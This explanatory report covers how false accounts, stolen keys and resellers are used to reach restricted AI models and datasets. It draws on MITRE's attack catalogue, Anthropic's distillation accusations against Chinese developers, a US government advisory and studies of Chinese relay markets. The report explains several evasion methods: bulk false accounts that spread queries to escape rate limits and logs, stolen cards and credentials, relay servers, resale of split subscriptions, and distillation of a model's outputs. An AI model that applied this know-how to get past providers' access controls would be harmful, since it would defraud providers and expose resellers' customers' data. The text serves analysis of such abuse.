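# False and borrowed accounts as a route to restricted AI models, APIs and datasets

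## Why do AI companies put models and data behind accounts?

An account is a company's record of a customer, containing a name, an email address, usually a means of payment, and a history of use. Companies that run large AI models give access mostly through accounts, as do many dataset holders and some developers who publish a model's files for download. The customer signs up, accepts terms and receives a password or key, and the company can then decide what that account may do.

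A false account is one opened under an invented or borrowed identity, or on behalf of a person or company that the provider excludes. A provider is a company that runs a model and offers paid or free access to it. A borrowed credential is a password or key to a genuine account, held by someone other than the account's owner. The owner may have lent it, rented it out or leaked it, or someone may have stolen it.

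Accounts can control access to a model because its weights, the numbers that training produces, normally stay on computers that the provider owns or rents. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the provider can stop answering at any time.

### One request, from sign-up to answer

Suppose a small firm wants to use a language model to sort its customers' emails. An employee signs up with the provider by entering an email address and perhaps a phone number, accepting the terms and adding a payment card. The provider can see those details, along with the card's country, the connection's network address, the time and the type of browser. It can refuse the sign-up immediately, for instance because the card comes from a country it does not serve. An ordinary sign-up often does not include identity proofing, which means checking that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person claiming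 it.

The employee then creates an API key. The API lets software send requests to a model. The key is a long secret string that the firm's program attaches to every request, and the provider's servers use it to look up the account. Anyone who holds the key can use it. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes an early example. A user of a mathematics website built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model got hold of the site's API key and could have used it to spend the site's whole query budget. Those requests would have carried the site's credentials.

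When an email arrives, the firm's program sends the key, the name of a model and the text. Before answering, the servers check that the key is valid and that the account is in credit, in good standing and allowed to use that model. They also compare the account's recent traffic with its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a given period. If a request fails any of these checks, the servers return an error message.

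If the request passes, the model produces an answer. The provider may run automatic filters over the prompt, the answer or both, and block what they flag. It then adds the tokens used to the bill and logs at least the account, the time and the amount of use. It may also log the prompt and answer, unless the customer has a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider keeps neither. If the provider later finds something wrong, it can lower the account's limits, cancel the key or close the account.

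### Five jobs for one record

An account lets a provider charge customers, ration use, exclude some people, attribute conduct and cut off access. Some of these functions depend much more than others on knowing who the customer really is.

Of the reasons for requiring accounts, billing depends least on knowing who the user really is. Every answer uses computing time, and the provider needs an account to bill for it. A false name does little harm here as long as the payment is valid. The problem arises when one person uses the account and another pays. In its entry on stolen cloud customer credentials, MITRE says unauthorised model use could cost the victim thousands of dollars a day.

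Rationing use through accounts is harder. Providers cap free use, and they cap paying customers' use so that a few do not crowd out the rest. MITRE also recommends such caps as a security measure, because they limit how much an attacker can learn from a model in a given time. But the caps apply to each account, so someone with fifty accounts gets fifty allowances.

A provider needs true facts about people to exclude them. It may refuse people in certain countries because of sanctions, export rules, local law or its own policy, and it may also refuse children, competitors or customers it has banned before. A request doesn't show whether its sender belongs to one of these groups, so the provider has to infer this from what the customer typed at sign-up and from technical traces such as the network address. The customer has some control over both.

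Attribution means linking conduct to a customer over time. A provider can infer almost nothing from one request for a persuasive email, but it can infer a lot from four hundred such requests on one account, each impersonating a different bank. The inference about the customer fails if someone else uses the account. Security researchers showed that an intruder on someone's computer could take the login token of a desktop chat application and then act as that user. According to MITRE, the intruder could read the victim's chats, run up charges on a metered plan, or send so many messages that the service banned the victim.

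As a last resort, a provider can cut off a user's access by closing an account or cancelling a key. It can't do this when an assistant answers visitors who have not signed in, as some do. In another experiment in MITRE's catalogue, researchers relayed a malicious program's commands through two public assistants that browsed the web for anonymous users. Even where users have accounts, closing one works only to the extent that opening another is slow, expensive or risky.

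### Four routes to a model

The firm in the example used an API account held directly with the provider. Other routes change who knows what about the customer.

| Route | Who runs the sign-up | How the customer usually pays | What can happen after misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription to a website or app | The provider | Nothing, or a flat monthly fee | The provider limits or closes the account |
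| Direct API account | The provider | By the token | The provider cancels the key or closes the account |
| Cloud platform that hosts the model | The cloud company | By use, on the general cloud bill | The cloud company acts, alone or at the provider's request |
| Gated repository | The repository or the owner of the files | Often nothing | The owner can refuse further downloads |

A subscriber pays a flat fee however many questions they ask, so any capacity they don't use is worth money to somebody else. An API customer has no such surplus because they pay for each request.

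Cloud platforms such as those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google let a business use a model through the account it already has for storage and servers. The cloud company then sits between the user and the model's developer. It holds the customer's details and sees the sign-in, and its contract with the developer determines how much of this information the developer receives. A cloud credential can also give broader access than an API key, since it may work for databases and servers as well as a model. Someone who steals one for other reasons may therefore gain access to a language model too.

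A gated repository is a page for a model or dataset whose files only approved users, or users who have accepted terms, can download. According to MITRE, the conditions for obtaining such material range from giving a name or email address to holding cloud keys or making a written request. An owner that hosts the files itself also learns something about who downloaded them. The account controls access only at the download. After that, users can run or open the files on their own machines, and closing the account does not remove them.

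### Distillation

Distillation worries providers more than most other uses of accounts. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and stores each answer beside its prompt. Training then adjusts the student's weights θ to make those answers more probable, by minimizing the average of −log p_θ(y | x), where x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer. A developer that runs both models can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. An outsider with an API account usually gets only the text, or a small part of those probabilities, and compensates by collecting more answers.

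Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a provider may allow customers to do the same. Distillation without permission is disputed. Commercial terms commonly forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model. MITRE lists the method under "Extract AI Model" and links it to theft of intellectual property. That wording favours the provider, since a breach of contract is not automatically theft.

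The method works even on a service that reveals only its answers. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers queried public machine-translation services, collected the sentences and their translations, and trained copies on them. The copies were close enough that inputs designed to cause errors in them also caused errors in the original services.

Distillation is hard to control through accounts because it requires so many answers. A single account that requests them all hits its rate limit and leaves a conspicuous log, but someone who spreads the questions over many accounts can avoid both.

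### Two entries in a catalogue of attacks

ATLAS gives each method of attack a name and a number, and two of its entries concern accounts directly. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a move to monthly updates of ATLAS. The wording here comes from the July 2026 data file.

MITRE's entry "Establish Accounts" (AML.T0021) covers creating an account to help target a victim, reach resources needed to prepare an attack, or impersonate the victim. Its entry "Valid Accounts" (AML.T0012) covers abusing an existing account, including through API keys as well as usernames and passwords. MITRE marks both entries "Realized", the highest of its three maturity grades, above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible".

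MITRE classes account creation as "Resource Development", a stage of preparation, and the abuse of existing accounts as "Initial Access" or "Privilege Escalation". The distinction is a little artificial for a model behind a sign-up page, because anyone with a new account that can send requests already has access.

Among the case studies under "Establish Accounts", the closest to getting past a restriction on access involves Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Its private code repository required a login, but a wrong setting let anyone register. A security researcher registered and found credentials for the company's cloud storage, which held unreleased applications and raw video. In two other cases, researchers used false accounts as bait. One registered an organisation in a real company's name on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and employees of that company joined it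 and uploaded private models. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, re-registered abandoned account names on the same platform so that software still looking for the old models would fetch Unit 42's replacements. In three more cases, people used others' details to open accounts with tax or financial services and got past a face check.

Under "Valid Accounts", MITRE lists the stolen cloud credentials and desktop login tokens already described, as well as a government email account that Russian hackers took over and used to send malware. The distinction between the two entries is less clear in another case. A researcher testing the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service, began by creating an ordinary user account in the workspace, but MITRE files this under the abuse of existing accounts.

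Each entry has two countermeasures, one for models and data in storage and one for live services. For new accounts, MITRE advises providers to verify identities before granting access, so that a new account "cannot automatically access" protected models or services, but it doesn't specify how rigorous the verification must be. For the abuse of existing accounts, it advises providers to limit each approved identity to what it needs, authenticate users of live services, and monitor their queries for misuse. MITRE gives no figures on how well these measures work.

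### Who can see a sign-up

MITRE's older and broader catalogue, ATT&CK, describes how intruders attack computer networks in general. Its entry T1585 is the counterpart of AML.T0021, but its advice is much more pessimistic. *Establish Accounts* (2020) says that preventive controls cannot easily stop the practice, because it happens "outside of the scope of enterprise defenses and controls". It says detection is likely to be difficult too, and suggests looking for the attacker at a later stage, such as the first phishing email.

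The typical victim in MITRE's ATT&CK does not run the service where the attacker signs up. A hospital, for example, cannot inspect new registrations at an email company or a social network, even if one belongs to somebody preparing to deceive its staff. MITRE also mentions people who register for free trials to obtain computing resources. In a data-theft campaign it describes, the attackers opened trial accounts with Salesforce, a maker of customer-management software, and used them to register malicious applications. Salesforce was in a position to notice those sign-ups, but the companies that stored their data with it were not.

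Like Salesforce, an AI provider owns its sign-up page and is often the target as well. It can ask for more evidence, delay a new account, start it on low limits, compare it with accounts it has banned and monitor everything it does afterwards. The general catalogue's pessimism therefore does not carry over to a provider that sells directly, but it applies more strongly when the customer comes through a cloud platform or a reseller, because someone else then owns the sign-up page.

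### The account and the person

A provider wants to control which people and organisations get access, but it checks accounts. Even complete data from its own sign-up page would not remove this difficulty.

An account check can settle whether to allow a request only if the account record truthfully names a real customer, the person sending the request is that customer or someone the customer may properly let in, and the customer is acting on its own behalf. An invented identity fails the first condition. A stolen key fails the second, because the record is accurate but the wrong person is sending the request. The third condition is the hardest to check. A real person can sign up with real documents, use the account personally and pass the answers to a company that the provider excludes, while everything the provider can verify about the account is true.

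A provider cannot simply require one person per account. Twenty programmers at a firm may legitimately share a key, and a company that builds a product on a model sends thousands of users' requests through one account. In the provider's logs, such a product can look much like an unauthorised reseller, which forwards other people's requests in breach of the provider's terms. MITRE notes that commercial resellers spread their traffic across different accounts and several cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to identify and block.

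## What have false accounts been used to take?

Most of what the public knows about false accounts at AI providers comes from disputes over distillation, and most of the figures come from Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February, June and September 2026, it accused Chinese developers of using accounts in other names to reach Claude and training their own models on its answers. The developers allegedly took text in the form of answers, code, grades and written-out reasoning. Anthropic does not allege that any of them reached Claude's weights.

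### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. It wanted Claude's skill at using other programs as tools and at agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million. Its exchanges covered similar skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

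DeepSeek's share was far smaller, at just over 150,000, but its requests were the most varied. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives a student model the steps to imitate as well as the result. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek also had Claude produce harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics.

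Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide well-reasoned insights, a request any business might make. The company says it recognised a campaign when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Recognising that many accounts have one operator is easier than identifying the operator. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. That is good evidence of a common operator, but it doesn't show who the operator was. To name the companies, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that travel with a request) and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles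 of senior Moonshot staff.

For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic was monitoring the campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch alone does not show who was behind the traffic, because many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the underlying records.

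### Alibaba and the daily arithmetic

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against a much bigger company, Alibaba. In a letter sent on 10 June to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee, it alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and Bloomberg also saw a copy. According to Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*, the operators sought Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities.

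The February totals average about 670 exchanges per account, and the Alibaba totals about 1,150. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, counting both the first and the last, so it averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account.

Judged only by its daily volume of 26 requests, an average Alibaba account could have belonged to an ordinary office worker. Someone who asks a chatbot a question every twenty minutes through an eight-hour working day sends 24 requests. A programmer can exceed that in a single task, because a coding tool may call the model again at every step.

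The averages hide how heavily some accounts were used. Anthropic said in February that new accounts replaced those it banned, so few accounts may have lasted a whole campaign. If Alibaba's accounts survived five days on average, each sent about 230 exchanges a day. The February average is even less representative. Anthropic said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means at least 3,400 per account, five times the average for the three companies together.

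In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave more figures, some for short periods. These figures allow the same calculation for other campaigns.

| Campaign, on Anthropic's figures | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Unknown |
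| Alibaba (June letter) | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |

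The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that the 273 accounts carried all the exchanges counted in those ten days. Without that row, the daily rates per account still range from about 6 to 860. At its peak, Alibaba was sending a request from each account about every 100 seconds, day and night, a rate no one could keep up by typing. Moonshot's accounts each sent fewer requests than many casual users do.

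The September total for Alibaba is also hard to reconcile with the June letter. In September, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May or early June, more than 120 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, over three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew sharply around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June, but it does not say which.

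### Other people's questions

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies: the three from February, Alibaba, the phone maker Xiaomi, SenseTime, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic alleges that some of these companies sent their own customers' prompts to Claude.

Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar, but only with selected customers who reached its models through certain third-party coding tools. In a milder case, Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to make training data.

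When a developer relays a customer's live request to a restricted model, the customer gets a better answer than the developer's own model might have given, and the developer gets a realistic prompt with a strong answer. Invented prompts are a poor substitute because real customers bring messy problems and half-finished code. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered its models' detailed reasoning, which it withholds from customers.

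Those customers had no reason to think an American company would receive their data. Anthropic describes an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise whose requests contained internal code and working credentials from several companies. Another user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it forwarded their requests.

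Anthropic can see from its servers that such prompts arrived, but not what Kimi showed its users, so the claim that Moonshot displayed Claude's answers needs further evidence. Anthropic presumably has some, because it considered the same charge against Xiaomi and found no sign of it, but it has not explained how it distinguished the two cases.

False accounts have also been used to get more ordinary work done. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build the software with which they develop models, and Zhipu's staff used it to write and filter training tasks. This benefit is different from distillation, and many paying customers get it openly.

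Buyers could get some of the transcripts without holding a false account themselves. Anthropic says SenseTime bought exchanges from data vendors who had collected them from other people's use of Claude, and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. Reselling also complicates attribution, because an account tied to one company may carry requests from others. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

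### Six companies in a government advisory

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made their own accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, it was the US government's most detailed public account of the practice up to then.

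The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic lists the same companies except StepFun, and also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime.

They describe requests that reached the models through their developers' APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that pass requests to many models and hide details of the user, and unauthorised resellers. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another.

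The agencies make stronger claims than Anthropic did about the effect of distillation. They call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and say it greatly shortened their timetables and cut their costs. They link it to products including DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba's Qwen family. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

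Some of the agencies' details conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and another is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, a month after R1, so none of these three can have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept issuing updates under the V3 name through 2025, but in that case the dates they give are wrong.

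The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, run and build on the model. Moonshot would not have needed an account or had to evade any restriction to use it. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model whose outputs they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not the use was improper.

Anthropic's published account does not support the agencies' most serious claim about Kimi K3, that Moonshot trained it on "significant" data extracted from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the White House made the same charge in July. But in September Anthropic said Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of Claude models. It acknowledged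 one distillation case involving Fable, and the only attempt on Fable that it described was by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic may have withheld something, or the agencies may have had other evidence.

These errors do not undermine the broader finding that Chinese developers collected American models' outputs on a large scale, but they make the lists a poor guide to which model was trained on which other model's outputs. The agencies do not explain how they know what they assert in the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a reader cannot tell whether they had their own intelligence or relied on the American companies.

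### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed, a technology news site, noted that none of the three named in February had responded publicly when it covered the allegations. Alibaba gave Bloomberg no comment in June. In September, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot had declined to comment and that DeepSeek had not answered a query sent outside office hours. Silence is weak evidence for or against the allegations, particularly from companies facing possible US sanctions.

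The Chinese government has responded on their behalf, mainly to the joint advisory. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears. According to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It added that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

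The two sides agree on much of this. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company distils its own models. They disagree about permission. DeepSeek published R1's weights on terms that expressly allow others to distil it, as 林 points out, so an American firm that distils it breaks no rule. Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of Claude. The ministry's comparison works as a defence of distillation, but it does not address the alleged false identities and stolen payment cards.

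*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected sceptical reactions to the February disclosure from Western critics, many of whom pointed to how Anthropic had obtained its own training data. Authors had accused the company of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It also faced a case over material taken from Reddit.

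The charge of hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's moral claim, because a company that trained on other people's writing without asking is badly placed to call it theft when someone trains on its model's writing. But the charge doesn't affect whether Anthropic is right about who was behind the 24,000 accounts.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

American claims about the effect of distillation vary in strength, and the three agencies' "critical core" is the strongest. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That wording leaves open whether the copies are as good. Anthropic had said in February that the Chinese labs' rapid advances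 depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how many answers it kept after filtering or how much worse its model would have been without them.

The number of exchanges could understate or overstate their value for training. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of the 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure had run to 10,000 tokens, which is a high estimate, the total would be 1.5 billion, or about a hundredth of one per cent of that. But the last stages of training use far less data and can still change a model's abilities a great deal. DeepSeek made smaller models from other developers much better at reasoning with about 800,000 examples, most of them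 generated by R1. By comparison, 150,000 good examples is a useful quantity, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be far more than anyone needs for a single training run.

Anthropic says its own experiments showed significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figures and does not describe the student models, so others cannot judge whether the result applies to a student that is already close to the teacher in ability. The accused companies kept paying for access, replaced banned accounts and changed methods when Anthropic blocked them, which is indirect evidence that they found the answers valuable.

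Researchers interviewed in July for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that the US government had shown no evidence for its claim about Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. A developer that distils another model's answers also still needs an efficient design, a working data centre and a capable base model, which takes computing power, engineering and enormous amounts of other text.

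Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It said that Chinese successes achieved through distillation make these controls look less effective than they are. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and cheap Chinese imitations threaten its sales. The Chinese companies and their government want credit for catching up by their own efforts.

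On the most plausible reading of the evidence, distillation saved these companies time and money in the later stages of training, especially on coding and reasoning. Nothing published so far shows that it was the core of their work.

### Who could check the claims?

The decisive records are private, since Anthropic holds the sign-up details, payment traces and prompts, and the accused companies hold their training data. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but only someone with an accused company's data and computers could do that. A lawsuit might force both sides to produce records, but Lichtenberg noted in February that Anthropic had not announced one.

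When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model themselves. A downloaded copy of Kimi runs on the tester's own machine and cannot pass questions to Claude, so its scores measure Kimi alone, though they don't show how it learned. The online service is harder to judge, because if Moonshot was relaying requests to Claude, Claude wrote some of the answers that users praised.

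Other providers offer partial corroboration. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Anthropic says Google published its own tracker of hostile distillation in 2026. These companies have separate logs, so their agreement carries some weight. But they compete with the Chinese developers and share information about suspected campaigns with one another, so their reports are not fully independent.

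China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot routed sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reported that Alibaba's much larger campaign is not the focus. The investigation does not establish that either company sent the data. But it may become the most interesting check on whether they did, because the regulator has no interest in helping Anthropic and is far better placed than any foreign researcher to obtain the server records that would show where questions from Kimi's customers went.

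## How does the resale of blocked or discounted access work?

A programmer in China who wants to use Claude can rent a share of a reseller's account instead of opening a false one. The customer pays in yuan and gets a key issued by the reseller. Each request goes to the reseller's server, which forwards it under one of the reseller's accounts and passes back the answer. The provider sees only the reseller's account and network address, plus whatever the prompt reveals about the customer.

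Resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations, advertise openly on mainstream websites, according to Dagher, Xiao and Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are resellers, though that count comes from a single occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) puts the number of resellers in China in the tens of thousands but gives no source for the estimate.

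### Suppliers, resellers and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest description of the trade. Almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. Merchants at the top register accounts in bulk or buy them from their holders. Other suppliers provide phone numbers, payment cards and foreign network connections, and some recruit real people to pass identity checks. The reseller pools the accounts, spreads requests across them, replaces any that the provider closes and collects the money. Its customers are individuals, firms, app developers and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

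Some of the accounts belong to real companies. IANS reports that, as American controls tightened, resellers set up shell companies in South-East Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. Brokers also buy unused credits from startups. For *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) wrote to several brokers, and one said its account could spend $100,000 a day.

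When a provider bans one reseller's accounts, the merchants still have others to sell and the customers can switch to a competitor. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Chinese law also gives operators a reason to stay small. Offering an AI service in China without registration and a security assessment is illegal, but Qian says small resellers mostly go unpunished and that the risk grows with the business.

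Network data supports this. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a scan by the security firm Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The first group was spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 per cent of the servers, so no single hosting company could end the trade. All but 58 of those servers ran one of two freely available programs, so a new operator has little software to write. There may be fewer businesses than servers, because one reseller can run many servers, and Qian says some developers have built their own relays to keep their data private.

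### Who buys?

Qian lists professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists among the buyers, as well as companies that use resold access for internal work. Claude attracts buyers mostly because it is good at programming. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a 2026 WIRED article, describes academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred it to domestic models for writing code.

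Nobody has published a count of buyers, and Qian relied partly on informal conversations, but rival AI labs are very unlikely to be most of them. Anthropic has accused seven companies, while Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to just 304 of the relays. Labs may still account for much of the traffic, given the volume Anthropic attributes to Alibaba alone.

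Traffic volumes do not show what buyers use the access for. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the prompts. Ordinary programming produces the same imbalance, because a coding tool sends long files and the conversation so far with each request and may get back only a few lines. A lab collecting training data would probably want longer answers.

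Qian therefore objects to Anthropic and the White House describing these networks as tools that a few Chinese labs designed for distillation. She describes the labs as some of the customers of a much larger market. Anthropic's own finding that several labs sent requests through one pool of accounts fits her description.

### How can access cost a tenth of the official price?

Qian says resellers usually charge one yuan, or 14 cents at about seven yuan to the dollar, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Some charge less. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He gives the rate as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but the package price works out at 0.13 yuan, or less than two US cents, per dollar of credit. That is close to the 97.8 per cent discount he lists for the cheapest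 of 49 resellers.

Prices vary across the trade. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 three resellers charged from 0.29 to 7.25 times the official rate for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. One of them charged 9 per cent more than the official price for every OpenAI and Google model tested. The brokers who wrote to startup founders offered 40 to 50 per cent off.

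Free credits are a well-documented source of cheap access for resellers. Anthropic has given new accounts $5 of credit, according to Qian. A reseller charging a tenth of the official price gets 50 cents for that credit, so it profits only if opening the account costs less. Lenhard, as an engineer at a company that routes requests to AI models, saw users open accounts in bulk to collect credits. Team Cymru also says that account sellers exploit promotional offers.

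Splitting a flat-rate plan can bring in much more. Suppose a $200-a-month plan allows usage worth V dollars at per-request prices. A reseller that sells all of it at a fraction p of the official price earns pV and breaks even when V = 200/p. If it charges 10% of the official price, the plan must allow usage worth $2,000 at official prices for it to break even, and if it charges 2%, $10,000. Qian says such plans are far cheaper than the same usage bought by the token, but she doesn't give a figure for V. The method is well established, since the program on most of the relays first counted can convert subscriptions into API access and bill each user separately. It is unknown how much of the trade depends on this method.

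Stolen payment cards reduce the reseller's cost to almost nothing. Qian could not establish how many accounts come from this source. Lenhard's study also describes the use of stolen cards, along with resellers who route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. But Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, notes that Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread, which is better evidence of the methods in use than of how common they are.

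A reseller can also charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. The tests by Zhang and colleagues provide evidence of this for some OpenAI and DeepSeek models. For Claude, it remains an allegation, though buyers often complain that answers seem "dumbed-down". Customers also suspect resellers of inflating token counts. Some of the extra cost has an innocent explanation, because providers charge less for text that the same account has recently sent, and a reseller that keeps switching accounts loses that discount.

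The most serious allegation, that resellers sell customers' conversations, has the least evidence. A reseller can store every prompt and answer that passes through its server, and records of a coding assistant at work make good training data. Some Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access only serves to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs. She says that systematic collection and sale "remains unverified", but later in the same article says that the data "demonstrably" reaches downstream markets. Her main example is a group of public datasets of Claude's answers with no stated origin, which anyone with an account could have made.

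Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying such transcripts, which lends the allegation some support. Contrary to what Qian argues, a reseller could offer prices of 5 or 10 per cent without selling its logs if it used an account bought with a stolen card or a heavily used flat-rate plan.

### Which model does the customer get?

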